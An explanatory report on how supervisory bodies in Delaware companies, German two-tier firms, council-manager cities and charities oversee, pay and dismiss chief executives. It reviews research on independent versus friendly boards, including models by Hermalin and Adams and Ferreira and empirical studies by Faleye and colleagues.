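# How boards oversee and remove chief executives, and what this means for safety boards at AI companies

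## What supervisory bodies are and what powers they hold over a chief executive

A chief executive runs an organisation from day to day on behalf of shareholders, voters, members or donors. These people seldom watch the chief executive themselves, so a smaller group does it for them. Depending on the organisation, this group may be called a board of directors, a supervisory board, a city council, a board of trustees or a trust. In this report, "supervisory body" means any such group whose job is to oversee a chief executive without running the organisation itself. Usually the same body hires the chief executive and can dismiss him or her.

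Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal hands a task to an agent, and trouble comes only when the agent both knows more about the work and wants something different. Knowing more would do no harm if a chief executive wanted exactly what the shareholders want, and shareholders who could see everything could refuse to reward decisions they disliked. But when a chief executive who would enjoy running a bigger company supplies the forecasts for a proposed takeover, the shareholders cannot easily tell an honest forecast from a hopeful one, even years later, because bad luck and bad judgement produce similar results.

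Putting a board in between narrows this gap but does not close it. Most outside directors work part-time, and much of what they read comes from management. In *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, a survey of the research, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) doubt that a board can catch managers' misconduct directly. They think a board at best relies on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes the press. A board also adds a second delegation, since directors are themselves agents of whoever picked them and have their own interests.

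### Who sits on the body, and who chose them

American companies have a one-tier board, on which executives and outsiders sit together. Much of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs others who manage it, and the shareholders elect the directors. Outsiders have come to hold most board seats. Dallas's *The Multiple Roles of Corporate Boards of Directors* reports that the average board of a US public company had five inside directors in 1973 and two, out of eleven directors, in 1998.

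Delaware law gives founders a lot of freedom to depart from this pattern. In the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, they can let one class of shares elect particular directors or give some directors more votes than others. They can also form a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This form does not by itself change who elects the directors or who can dismiss the chief executive. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, but their boards are unusual because of separate arrangements for choosing directors.

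A large German company has a management board, which runs it, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Nobody may sit on both. Under the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), employees elect half of the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 staff. The board has twelve members in the smaller of these companies and twenty in those with more than 20,000 employees. On a board of twenty, the employees' ten seats go to seven people who work at the company and three trade union representatives. Although this two-tier structure separates supervisors from management, supervisors can still have ties to the company. Dallas points out that German supervisory boards include employees and people who do business with the firm.

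Many American cities have something close to a two-tier board. Voters elect a council, which hires a professional manager as chief executive. The National Civic League's *Model City Charter*, a template for cities writing or revising their charters, recommends a council of five to nine members on staggered four-year terms, so that part of the council is up for election every two years. The mayor presides and votes but has no administrative duties. A professional code of ethics requires city managers to stay out of elections for the council that employs them. Company chief executives have no such rule, and many have had considerable influence over who joins the board.

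Charities and universities have no shareholders. In a Delaware nonstock corporation, the usual form for a charity there, members take the place of stockholders unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Often the trustees are the only members and fill vacancies themselves, so no one outside the board elects them. Most private universities in the United States work this way, though some have a few seats for alumni. Governors or legislators commonly appoint the trustees of public universities. At both kinds of university, the trustees hire the president.

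### The five powers

Every supervisory body has some version of five powers over the chief executive: it appoints and dismisses them, sets their pay, approves major decisions and obtains information. In a questionnaire cited by Adams and colleagues, only 26 per cent of directors said that succession, hiring and firing were part of their job, while 45 per cent said they oversee top management and 75 per cent said they set strategy and overall direction. The survey dates from the early 1990s and few of the directors were American, so the figures only hint at how directors see their role.

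A German supervisory board appoints a manager for at most five years and cannot renew the appointment until its last year, so it must decide at least every five years whether to keep a chief executive. Under the model charter, a council appoints the manager for an indefinite term, because the drafters thought a fixed term would reduce the council's freedom to remove the manager. Delaware law leaves the length of the term to the bylaws and the board.

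**Setting pay.** In all these forms, the body that appoints the chief executive also sets the pay, at least formally. Under German law, the supervisory board should as a rule cut the agreed pay if the company's position worsens so much that continuing to pay it would be unfair to the company. Such a duty is rare elsewhere.

**Approving decisions.** A Delaware board can in principle decide anything that the law does not reserve to shareholders, and it can delegate nearly all of that authority to a committee of directors, though a committee cannot change the bylaws. A German supervisory board may not take over management, but either it or the company's articles must list types of transaction that need its consent. If the board refuses, the managers can ask the shareholders' meeting to approve the transaction, which requires three quarters of the votes cast. City councils pass the budget and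 ordinances, but under the model charter their members may not order the manager to hire or fire any subordinate.

**Obtaining information.** Supervisory bodies differ most in this power. German managers must report to the supervisory board on plans at least once a year and on the course of business at least once a quarter. Any one member of the supervisory board can demand a further report, which goes to the whole board. The board can also inspect the company's books and hire its own experts. In companies of public interest, such as listed ones, audit committee members can put questions to certain department heads through the committee's chair, but the managers must be told without delay. An American city council can subpoena witnesses and take testimony under oath, and must commission an independent audit every year. Outside such inquiries, council members are supposed to deal with city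 staff only through the manager, though under the charter's commentary they may ask department heads for facts they need.

A Delaware director can inspect the company's books for purposes related to the job. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers. Courts impose a minimum duty to monitor, but a director who mostly reads what management sends is generally within the law.

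### Formal and real authority

That last fact suggests that a body can hold all five powers on paper and decide very little. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made this idea precise in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

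In their model a superior and a subordinate must pick one project from several that look alike until somebody studies them. At least one is a disaster, so a person who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than choose blindly. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the subordinate with probability $e$. Both can raise their chances by working harder, at a cost. If the superior has learned the values, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate has, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, provided their interests overlap enough for his choice to beat doing nothing. Write $B$ for what her own favourite is worth to her, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, for the share of $B$ that she can expect from his. Before the cost of effort, her expected payoff is

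$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

The second term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority, which arise with probability $(1-E)e$. Suppose a board knows enough to judge one proposal in five ($E = 0.2$), while the chief executive knows enough to judge nine in ten ($e = 0.9$). The chief executive then effectively decides 72 per cent of the time and the board 20 per cent, while in the remaining 8 per cent no project goes ahead. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, even though the board votes on every project that goes ahead.

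The model also gives two reasons why closer supervision is not always better. First, the subordinate gains from studying projects only when the superior has not done so, so his incentive to look for good ones is proportional to $1-E$ and falls as she supervises more closely. Second, the higher $\alpha$ is, the less the superior gains by studying projects herself. A board that trusts its chief executive therefore has a good reason to know less, which is fine as long as the trust is warranted.

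### How a dismissal happens

In Delaware, the power to remove officers usually belongs to the board. The statute requires no particular reason, and bylaws commonly allow removal with or without cause. By default, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides the vote. On a board of nine, three votes are therefore enough if five directors attend. The bylaws can lower the quorum to a third, so that two votes are enough if three directors attend, or set stricter requirements. The directors can act without a meeting only if all of them sign a written consent, including the chief executive if he or she has a seat.

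A board can normally dismiss a chief executive despite an employment contract, which determines how much severance the company owes and which kinds of misconduct reduce or eliminate it. However, directors cannot remove a fellow director from the board. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* reports that the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, repeated this rule in Kurtz v. Holbrook (2010). A dismissed chief executive who is also a director therefore stays on the board until he or she resigns, the shareholders vote for removal, or a successor takes the seat at an election.

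Shareholders ordinarily cannot dismiss the chief executive. In Gorman v. Salamone (2015), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers, even though the man behind it held a majority of the stock. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* reports the court's reason, that such a bylaw would keep directors from one of their most important functions, and adds that a certificate of incorporation can give stockholders this power. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) explains that stockholders can amend the bylaws but cannot use that power to manage the company directly.

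Shareholders who want to remove a chief executive have to go through the directors. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any or all of the directors without giving a reason, then elect replacements who will dismiss the chief executive or reinstate one who has been dismissed. A company cannot use its bylaws to make removing directors harder. In Frechter v. Zier (2017), Vice Chancellor Glasscock struck down a bylaw that required two thirds of the votes. A company can, however, stagger its board, so that directors serve overlapping terms in classes. Shareholders can then by default remove directors only for cause, and with nine directors in three classes, a hostile majority needs two annual elections to win control.

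In Germany, a supervisory board can end a manager's appointment early only for "grave cause". This includes gross breach of duty, inability to manage the company properly, and a vote of no confidence by the shareholders' meeting, unless the vote was on plainly irrelevant grounds. The law requires the full supervisory board to decide, not a committee. The dismissal takes effect immediately and stands unless a final court ruling overturns it. Any dispute over pay under the employment contract is separate.

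Where employees hold half the seats, the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* requires up to three rounds of voting to dismiss a manager. The first needs two thirds of all members, which is 14 on a board of 20. If that fails, a four-person committee, normally split equally between shareholders and employees, has a month to make a proposal, after which a simple majority of 11 is enough. If the board splits ten to ten, the chair has a second vote in the next round. If the board cannot elect a chair by a two-thirds majority, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair alone. They can therefore dismiss a manager against the employees' wishes if they vote together, but the process is slow and the employees' representatives see all of it.

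German shareholders have less power over their supervisors than Delaware shareholders have over directors. Removing a supervisor usually takes at least three quarters of the shareholders' votes, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. Supervisors elected by employees answer to the employees. Shareholders can use the no-confidence vote instead, but the supervisory board still has to act on it.

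In a council-manager city, the council can remove the manager without specific grounds, but it has to state its reasons and let the manager answer them. Under the National Civic League's *Model City Charter*, the council first asks the manager to resign. If the manager declines, a majority of the council's total membership can pass a resolution that suspends the manager and sets out the reasons for removal. The manager then has fifteen days to reply in writing and can request a public hearing, held ten to fifteen days after the request. The council then votes again on removal, which also requires a majority of all members, so a few councillors cannot remove the manager at a thinly attended meeting. Some cities go further and require five votes out of seven. The manager receives full salary until the removal takes effect. The *Model City Charter* acknowledges that this procedure does not protect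 the manager's tenure and is meant to bring unjust charges into the open.

The three systems protect a chief executive in different ways. Delaware relies on the cost of ending the contract, Germany requires a reason for dismissal, and the city makes the dismissal public. Dismissal is easiest in Delaware, but it is also easiest to undo there if the shareholders with the votes side with the person dismissed.

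### What "independent" means

A board votes on its own chief executive, often with that person in the room, so American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Under the New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual*, a director counts as independent only if the board determines that he or she has no material relationship with the company and if none of the manual's specific disqualifications applies.

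Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* lists people who cannot count as independent directors. They include anyone who was an employee of the company within the past three years, anyone with a close relative who was an executive officer in that time, and anyone who received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of that period, with exceptions such as directors' fees. Serving as interim chief executive does not by itself disqualify a director. Business dealings do so only above a threshold, which Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* gives for the NYSE as $1 million or 2 per cent of the other firm's revenue, whichever is greater. An executive of a supplier with revenue of $200 million could therefore pass this part of the test even if the supplier sold the company $3 million of goods a year, though the board would still have to find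 the relationship immaterial.

The definition concerns independence from management, so a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director, as Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements Finalized* notes. The list of disqualifications does not include being friends with the chief executive, joining the board at the chief executive's suggestion, or joining after the chief executive took office. (Researchers call a director who arrived after the current chief executive "co-opted".) The definition also does not test whether a director understands the business. The directors' own colleagues apply the general test.

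Delaware law now builds on this definition. When someone challenges a listed company's transaction with an insider, the Delaware Code presumes that a director who meets the exchange's criteria is disinterested. The challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise, and the director's nomination by the interested person is not enough on its own.

Stock exchanges exempt a listed company from much of the independence requirement if one holder has more than half of the votes for directors. Such a "controlled company" needs neither a majority of independent directors nor independent committees for pay and nominations, though it still needs an independent audit committee. If it loses this status, it has to meet the ordinary rules within set periods, as Perkins Coie explains. Delaware's test for a controlling stockholder, which governs transactions with insiders, has a lower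 threshold. A third of the votes can be enough if the holder also has managerial authority and the two together give the holder as much power as a majority owner. Founders who run their own companies are the usual example. If such a founder has an outright majority of the votes, the directors can still dismiss the founder as chief executive, but the founder can then start replacing the directors.

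## The case for independent directors who monitor and dismiss

American stock exchanges require independent directors because of the view that managers run the company and the board's main job is to judge how well they do it and replace them if they do it badly. People who work for the chief executive, or who sell services to the company, have strong reasons to be lenient, so outsiders should hold most of the seats. Lawyers call this a monitoring board.

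### Separating those who decide from those who check

Fama and Jensen (1983) make an economic argument for this view in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They break a decision into four steps: proposing a course of action, approving it, carrying it out, and measuring the results and setting the rewards. The people who propose an action usually also carry it out, since whoever thinks of building a new factory tends to know most about how to build it. Fama and Jensen call proposing and carrying out "decision management", and approving and measuring "decision control". They argue that nobody should have exclusive rights over both the management and the control of a decision unless that person also bears most of the gains and losses.

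A restaurant owner who opens a bad second branch loses her own money, so there is little point in making her ask permission. A chief executive with 1 per cent of the shares loses one cent of every dollar that a bad takeover destroys, and may gain more than that from running a bigger company. Small firms can avoid this problem by having the people who make the decisions own the firm. But the firm must then choose its managers partly for their wealth, and owners with all their money in one business avoid risks worth taking. Large companies instead raise money from thousands of investors, who can each spread their risks. Those investors cannot all vote on every factory, so they leave a board to approve decisions and measure the results.

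Fama and Jensen point to large companies, big professional partnerships, mutual insurers and nonprofits. In all of these, the people making a decision bear only a small part of its consequences, and some kind of board can hire, dismiss and pay the top managers. They infer that separating management from oversight helps such organisations survive. The pattern is suggestive, but company law requires a board whether it helps or not. As Adams and colleagues point out, nobody can compare corporations with boards to corporations without them, because every corporation has one.

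Fama and Jensen expected several senior managers to sit on a company's board and be its most influential members, since managers know the business and can report on one another. They did not ask for a majority of independent outsiders, and they thought it natural for managers to nominate the outsiders, provided the company's internal controls worked well. The outsiders would settle disputes among managers and handle questions on which managers have an obvious conflict of interest, such as the chief executive's pay or replacement. Fama and Jensen accepted this much influence by managers because they counted on takeovers. If a board failed, somebody could buy the shares, or win the shareholders' votes, and replace the directors. By the same reasoning, outsiders on the board have much more to do where takeovers are difficult or impossible.

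### What a part-time board can do

Melvin Eisenberg, a legal scholar, made the stronger case for outsiders in his 1976 book *The Structure of the Corporation*. He found that few boards met for more than 36 hours a year and that directors spent about the same amount of time preparing, according to *The Revolution in Corporate Governance, The Monitoring Board, and The Director's Duty* (Dent, 1981). Directors at the largest multinationals have since increased their time to about seventeen hours a month, according to *Beyond the Board of Directors* (Alces, 2011), still only about a tenth of a full-time job.

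Part-time directors do not have enough time to run a large company. Eisenberg considered proposals for full-time directors, professional directors and boards with their own staff, but thought none of them was likely to succeed. He therefore asked what a part-time board could usefully do. He thought it should concentrate on selecting the chief executive, evaluating the results and removing a chief executive who fell short. He did not think advising the chief executive or formally authorising large transactions was very important.

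Judging a company's managers is easier than managing the company. A football club's owners can see that the team has finished last three years running without knowing how to coach, though they need to know whether half the players were injured. Eisenberg's board would set objectives in advance, compare the results with them, and check whether anything unforeseen had affected the results. It would leave long-range goals and major projects to the managers. Dent complains that Eisenberg and his followers never explained how a board should evaluate managers this way, or whether it needed its own staff to supply information. This is a serious gap, because most of what directors read comes from the managers they are judging.

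Fama and Jensen relied on managers who sit on the board to inform it about one another. Dent, drawing partly on field research by Myles Mace, describes managers who settle their differences beforehand and then present a united front, because subordinates can hardly defy a chief executive who is in the room. If Dent is right, adding managers gives the board more expertise but not much more candour. Outside directors were not always free of ties to management either. Eisenberg estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of them were lawyers or investment bankers, most of whom sold services to the company. Reformers therefore began to ask for "independent" directors and not merely "outside" ones.

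### How the view became a set of rules

Support for independent directors grew largely because of scandals. The Penn Central railroad, until then a very respectable company, collapsed in 1970. *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* (Gordon, 2007) recounts that the railroad's board had approved more than $100 million in dividends over the previous two years without realising how badly the company was doing. A few years later, the Watergate investigations uncovered bribes and illegal campaign contributions by large companies. More than fifty companies faced criminal prosecution or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, and another 400 came forward voluntarily. Senior managers had often known about the payments, but outside directors had not.

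By the end of the 1970s the SEC's chairman, the corporate bar and even the Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives, had endorsed the monitoring board. Gordon thinks the executives did so partly to avoid more drastic reforms, such as making large companies incorporate under federal law. The New York Stock Exchange began to require an audit committee of directors independent of management, though its definition of independence still allowed a director whose bank did ordinary business with the company.

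Britain took a less strict approach. In 1992, after several corporate failures, a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code of best practice, usually known as the Cadbury report. The committee wanted every listed company to have at least three non-executive directors, most of them independent of management, and an audit committee of non-executives. It also wanted companies to divide responsibilities at the top so that no one person had unchecked power. If the chief executive also chaired the board, the board needed a strong independent group with a recognised senior member. Companies didn't have to follow the code, but the London Stock Exchange required them to disclose where they hadn't and explain why.

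The United States made its rules compulsory after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress required listed companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors, and in 2003 the SEC set minimum conditions for who could serve on them. The New York Stock Exchange proposed requiring an independent majority on boards in 2002, and the SEC approved the final rules the next year. The exchange's rules also require non-management directors to meet regularly without managers present, which matters for dismissal because directors would find it hard to discuss replacing a chief executive who was in the room.

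Gordon estimates that independent directors held about 20 per cent of the seats on large companies' boards in 1950 and about 75 per cent in 2005. The 1950 figure is rough because he had to combine studies that used different samples and definitions, and he suspects it is too high.

These rules put people on the board who should find it easier to dismiss a chief executive, but they don't specify when a board should do so. The American reformers of 2002 and 2003 were mostly worried about false accounts, and an audit committee can do its work well without considering the chief executive's performance.

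### When a board should dismiss

A monitoring board has to distinguish bad management from bad luck, and economists have a standard way to describe the problem. Hermalin (2003), in *Trends in Corporate Governance*, supposes that a chief executive has some fixed ability that nobody can observe directly. The board starts with an estimate $\mu$ of that ability. It then sees a result $y$, which equals the ability plus luck, and revises the estimate to

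$$\hat\mu = \frac{\tau\mu + s\,y}{\tau + s}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the starting estimate, and $s$ is the precision of the result. The new estimate is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the more precise one. If the board sees several years of results, $y$ becomes their average and $s$ is multiplied by the number of years.

The board then compares this estimate with $\mu_R$, the ability it expects of a replacement. Hermalin includes the disruption of a dismissal in $\mu_R$, but it helps to write the cost of dismissal separately, as $k$. The board dismisses if

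$$\hat\mu < \mu_R - k.$$

For example, a board might expect a new chief executive to be average, so $\mu = 0$, with a variance of 1, so $\tau = 1$. A replacement would also be average. Luck affects any one year's result more than ability does, and has a variance of 4, so $s = 0.25$. If the first year's result is $-5$, the estimate falls to $-1$, because the board attributes a fifth of the shortfall to the chief executive and the rest to luck. A board with a dismissal cost of 0.5 now dismisses the chief executive, while one with a cost of 1.5 waits. If the second year is just as bad, the estimate falls to about $-1.7$ and the slower board dismisses too. After four years averaging $-5$, the estimate is $-2.5$, well past the point at which either board would dismiss.

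Acting quickly also risks dismissing a good chief executive. After the single bad year, there is still a 13 per cent chance that the chief executive is better than an average replacement, compared with about one in 5,000 after four such years. But a board that waited long enough never to dismiss a good but unlucky chief executive would keep many bad ones in the meantime.

Independence is meant to lower $k$, the cost of a dismissal. Part of $k$ falls on the company, which has to pay severance and get through some months of confusion, and directors ought to take that part into account. The rest falls on the directors themselves, who may have to confront a friend, admit that they chose the wrong person, or lose their seats if the chief executive fights back and wins. Suppose that the company's part is 0.5 for both boards, and that the slower board's directors face an extra personal cost of 1.0.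 After the first bad year, they keep a chief executive whom their shareholders would be better off without. Advocates of independent boards want to shrink that extra 1.0, though independence cannot make results less noisy or severance cheaper.

Hermalin himself has independence work in a different way. His directors like profits but find monitoring tiresome, and they choose the probability $p$ of learning the result $y$ at all. The more they care about profits relative to the effort, the higher is $\delta$, his measure of a board's diligence or independence. They monitor up to the point where

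$$\delta\,(V-\mu) = c'(p).$$

$V$ is the profit the company can expect if the board will learn the result and can act on it, so $V-\mu$ is the value of that information. The right side is the directors' marginal cost of monitoring. A higher $\delta$ leads to more monitoring and more dismissals, because a board that learns nothing keeps the chief executive it has. Independent directors should therefore monitor more and be more willing to dismiss.

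The same equation implies that even very independent directors have little reason to scrutinise a chief executive whom they already rate very highly. With the numbers above and no cost of dismissal, $V-\mu$ is about 0.18 for a chief executive whom the board expects to be average. For one with a starting estimate of 1, it is only about 0.002, because one year's result would hardly ever be bad enough to change the board's mind.

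### What should happen if the view is right

The main prediction is that poor results raise the chance of dismissal more when directors are independent. Researchers call the link between results and dismissal turnover-performance sensitivity. In the example, the two boards make different decisions after one bad year but the same decision after four, so the clearest differences should appear when results are bad but not yet disastrous. Researchers have tested the prediction by comparing boards with more and fewer outsiders, though companies choose their boards for reasons that may also affect company performance.

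Hermalin predicts that more diligent boards will hire more chief executives from outside the company, since a board that is ready to dismiss can take a risk on someone it knows less well. He also expects their chief executives to have shorter tenures, work harder and be paid more to make up for it. He cites American and British studies that found more outside hires where outsiders held more of the board seats.

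Gordon reports that many studies have found no significant effect of board independence on companies' overall performance. He argues that comparisons between companies miss the benefits because these are spread across the whole economy. On his account, stock prices have become informative enough for outsiders to judge managers without much inside knowledge, and honest disclosure by one company helps investors to judge managers at others. This may be true, but the studies would also find no difference between companies if independent directors achieved very little. The argument also depends on a stock price, which charities, cities and privately held companies don't have.

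### Why independent directors would bother

A director with no ties to the company may also have no particular reason to care about it. Fear of lawsuits does not seem to be enough to motivate such directors. Gordon cites research that found only about ten cases after 1980 in which outside directors paid their own money to settle securities fraud claims.

Fama and Jensen argue that outside directors monitor managers to protect their own reputations. Most outside directors hold senior positions elsewhere, and their future earnings depend on whether others think they can run and supervise large organisations. Serving on a board lets them show this ability, but if the company goes badly wrong under their supervision, the damage to their reputation costs them much more than they earned in fees.

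Dent doubts that the prospect of more board seats motivates every director, since a highly paid executive who regards a seat as an honour has little interest in a career as a director. Hermalin mentions that directors may avoid causing trouble to improve their chances of other seats. A reputation for dismissing chief executives could help a director if independent directors or large shareholders fill those seats, but it is a handicap if chief executives fill them, which reverses the incentive that Fama and Jensen describe. The reputation argument therefore depends on who controls nominations, so reformers want independent directors to control nominations as well as sit on the board.

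Share ownership is the more direct remedy. A director with $1 million in the company's stock loses $200,000 if a failing chief executive cuts the share price by a fifth, and that may be reason enough to confront the chief executive. In Hermalin's terms, the shares raise $\delta$. The exchange's independence test allows such holdings. But shares give directors a stake only in what shareholders want. A charity has no shares to give its trustees, and a company with a public mission cannot use shares to make its directors care about that mission.

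## The case for informed directors whom the chief executive trusts

Directors who own shares and are independent of the chief executive can still know too little to be useful. They rely on the chief executive to tell them which products are in trouble, which rivals might be for sale and what else the company could do with its money. The chief executive has some choice about how much to tell them. Some economists argue that a board too ready to intervene will be told less, and will therefore give worse advice and perhaps supervise less well.

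The argument depends on a board's advice being valuable. Eisenberg thought advising was a minor part of a board's work, but the Business Roundtable and the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model rules, both list it among a board's five main functions.

### Why a chief executive might keep quiet

Adams and Ferreira (2005) modeled the problem in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007. The chief executive in their model likes advice, because it makes the company more valuable and leaves the decision with her. She dislikes monitoring, which here means the board stepping in to choose the project itself. She may want a different project from the one that suits shareholders, and she values being in charge. If others learn that she isn't in charge, her subordinates may respect her less and other companies may be less keen to hire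 her. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower, who wrote in a magazine for directors that formally outvoting a chief executive is "tantamount to firing" one.

At the start, the shareholders choose how independent the board will be. Directors whose careers depend on the chief executive have more to lose by standing up to her, so a less independent board monitors less. Shareholders cannot write a contract that fixes how hard directors will monitor, but they can choose the directors. Because boards change slowly, the chief executive can count on that choice lasting.

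The company then faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. With probability $c$, only the chief executive learns the relevant facts about the company, and she decides whether to share them. Otherwise the board learns them too. The board next collects its own information and decides how hard to monitor. With probability $\pi$, the monitoring succeeds and the board imposes the project it prefers. With probability $1-\pi$, the chief executive keeps the choice and the board can only advise her.

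When a chief executive tells directors about the company's situation, they can combine this with what they know about the market and give her better advice. They also learn more about the alternatives to her favourite project, which makes it easier for them to override her. Adams and Ferreira show that she will therefore not share what she knows with a board that is too independent, so shareholders may do better with a friendlier one.

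### A simplified example

Suppose that good advice is worth 10 to the chief executive and losing control of the decision costs her 15. The board can neither advise nor overrule her unless she shares her information. (These numbers are a simplification and do not come from Adams and Ferreira.) If an informed board would overrule her with probability 0.8, she expects to lose $0.8 \times 15 = 12$ by talking, which is more than the advice is worth, so she tells the board nothing. If it would overrule her with probability 0.4, she expects to lose only 6 and tells it everything. In general, she talks if

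$$p < \frac{10}{15} = \frac{2}{3},$$

where $p$ is the probability that an informed board overrules her.

Suppose that good advice adds 20 to the value of the company and a well-informed intervention adds 30. The strict board adds nothing, because the chief executive tells it nothing. The friendlier one adds $20 + 0.4 \times 30 = 32$. Shareholders would prefer a strict board that is also well informed, which would add 44, but they cannot have one as long as the chief executive decides what to disclose. The best they can get is a board that overrules her slightly less than two thirds of the time, which adds almost 40. So even on this view, the ideal board is as strict as it can be without leading the chief executive to withhold information.

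The example counts the value of advice even when the board takes over, but in the full model the board advises only when the chief executive keeps the decision. With the same numbers, she would then talk only if $(1-p) \times 10$ exceeded $p \times 15$, and the limit would fall from two thirds to 0.4. So how friendly a board should be depends heavily on numbers that nobody can observe.

Adams and Ferreira give another reason for friendly boards, which applies even if the chief executive withholds nothing. A board that prefers a different project from hers has an incentive to slant its advice towards that project. She knows this, so she discounts the advice. The closer the board's preferences are to hers, the less reason it has to slant its advice and the more useful that advice becomes.

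### Separating advice from supervision

The chief executive's dilemma arises because the people who advise her can also overrule her. If one body only advises and another only supervises, she loses nothing by being frank with her advisers, and shareholders can make the supervisors as independent as they like. Adams and Ferreira conclude that rules requiring more independence can hurt shareholders in a company with a one-tier board but not in one with a two-tier board.

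This does not make two-tier boards better in general. A one-tier board that the chief executive trusts can use the same information to advise and to intervene, while separate supervisors must find their own. In the example, supervisors with no other source would never intervene, and the company would get only the 20 from advice. Adams and Ferreira find that a one-tier board can achieve the best possible result for shareholders more often than a two-tier board, although separation is sometimes the next best option. They would let shareholders choose between the two structures.

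Real two-tier boards also separate the roles less cleanly than the model does. A German supervisory board can refuse consent to some transactions, so a manager who consults it may be seeking advice from people who can block her plans. A company with a one-tier board can try to separate the roles with committees, and Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee does part of the work of a supervisory board. But if most directors sit on such committees, the chief executive is again taking advice from her supervisors.

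### What happens when most directors monitor

Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) studied boards of this kind in *The costs of intense board monitoring*. They counted a board as monitoring intensely if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the audit, pay and nominations committees. Their sample covered companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, from 1998 to 2006. Such boards became more common over the period. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight* puts their share of S&P 1500 companies at 48 per cent in 2000 and 65 per cent in 2004.

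Boards that monitored intensely tended to supervise better. At their companies, poor results did more to raise the chief executive's risk of losing the job, excess pay was lower and the accounts were more reliable. These findings fit the case for monitoring boards and count against the stronger claim that strict boards supervise worse because they hear less.

Advice seems to have suffered, though. Faleye and colleagues report that companies with intensely monitoring boards made worse acquisitions and took longer to complete them. They also spent less on research and development and obtained lower-quality patents. Faleye and colleagues think that a chief executive who does not see the board as supportive will prefer safe, routine projects to risky new ones. Overall, these companies had a lower Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets.

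An early draft of the study, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg* (2009), estimates some of these effects from 10,636 company-years, excluding financial firms and utilities. When a company with a heavily committed board announced an acquisition, its shares returned 1.5 percentage points less than those of other acquirers. With such a board, firm value was about 2 percentage points lower at companies with simple operations and about 12 points lower at complex ones, which presumably need more advice. This gap is what one would expect if the loss came from poor advice, though the figures in the published article may differ.

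None of this shows that chief executives were hiding anything. The 2009 draft offers a simpler explanation, that directors have a fixed amount of time and spend more of it on committee work. In one survey it cites, 84 per cent of directors said they were to some extent spending more time on monitoring and less on strategy. Companies were also worth more if they had more independent directors who sat on none of the three committees, but only if those directors had been on the board for over a year. This could be because those directors had more time, or because chief executives were franker with people who did not set their pay. If time is the problem, a company can fix it by appointing more directors, who need not be friendlier to the chief executive.

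The acquisition result can also be read in more than one way. *Board and Shareholder Monitoring Effects on M&A Performance Extremeness*, a study of deals between 1997 and 2006, found that closer monitoring was associated with smaller losses but also smaller gains. A board that blocks both the worst and the boldest deals may lower the average result and still suit an organisation that cannot survive a disaster. And since companies choose their boards, a company with more problems may both monitor more closely and be worth less. Adams and colleagues warn that comparing two companies can make one board structure look harmful even when each has the best board for its circumstances.

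### When the chief executive is the only insider

Boards used to include more senior managers besides the chief executive. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside to Full Board Independence* reports that the chief executive was the only employee on the board at 36 per cent of S&P 500 companies in 1999 and 75 per cent in 2015. The outside directors on such a board have no regular contact with the finance director or the head of research, and they learn much of what those managers know through the chief executive.

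In *The costs of a (nearly) fully independent board*, Faleye (2015) followed 2,900 American companies from 1998 to 2011 (20,086 company-years). When the chief executive was the only insider on the board, return on assets (operating profit divided by total assets) was 0.78 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 9.7 per cent. Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets, was 4.2 per cent lower. These estimates hold the share of independent directors constant, and that share had no significant effect on profits in the main comparison. The loss therefore seems to come from having no other managers on the board rather than from having many outsiders.

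Faleye found little sign that poor profits had led companies to remove managers from their boards. Companies that later removed every manager except the chief executive had earned 11.0 per cent on assets in the preceding years, and those that kept others had earned 11.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. He also studied 184 companies that the American rules of 2002 had forced to appoint a majority of independent directors. Some removed every manager except the chief executive, and others kept at least one more. From 2001 to 2004, the yearly change in return on assets was 3.3 percentage points worse in the first group, but Tobin's q did not differ detectably. The profit estimate is only just statistically significant and is about four times the size of his main estimate, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. The rules also left each company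 free to choose how to comply.

Faleye then checked whether lost information could be the reason. If so, the damage should be greatest at companies whose operations are simple enough to need little outside advice and whose projects are hard for outsiders to judge, such as those that spend heavily on research. Tobin's q was 5.6 per cent lower at these companies and 1.4 per cent lower at the rest, though a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The effect on profits did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some of the loss came from inexperience. Chief executives promoted from within did worse if they had never sat on the board, but only for their first two years.

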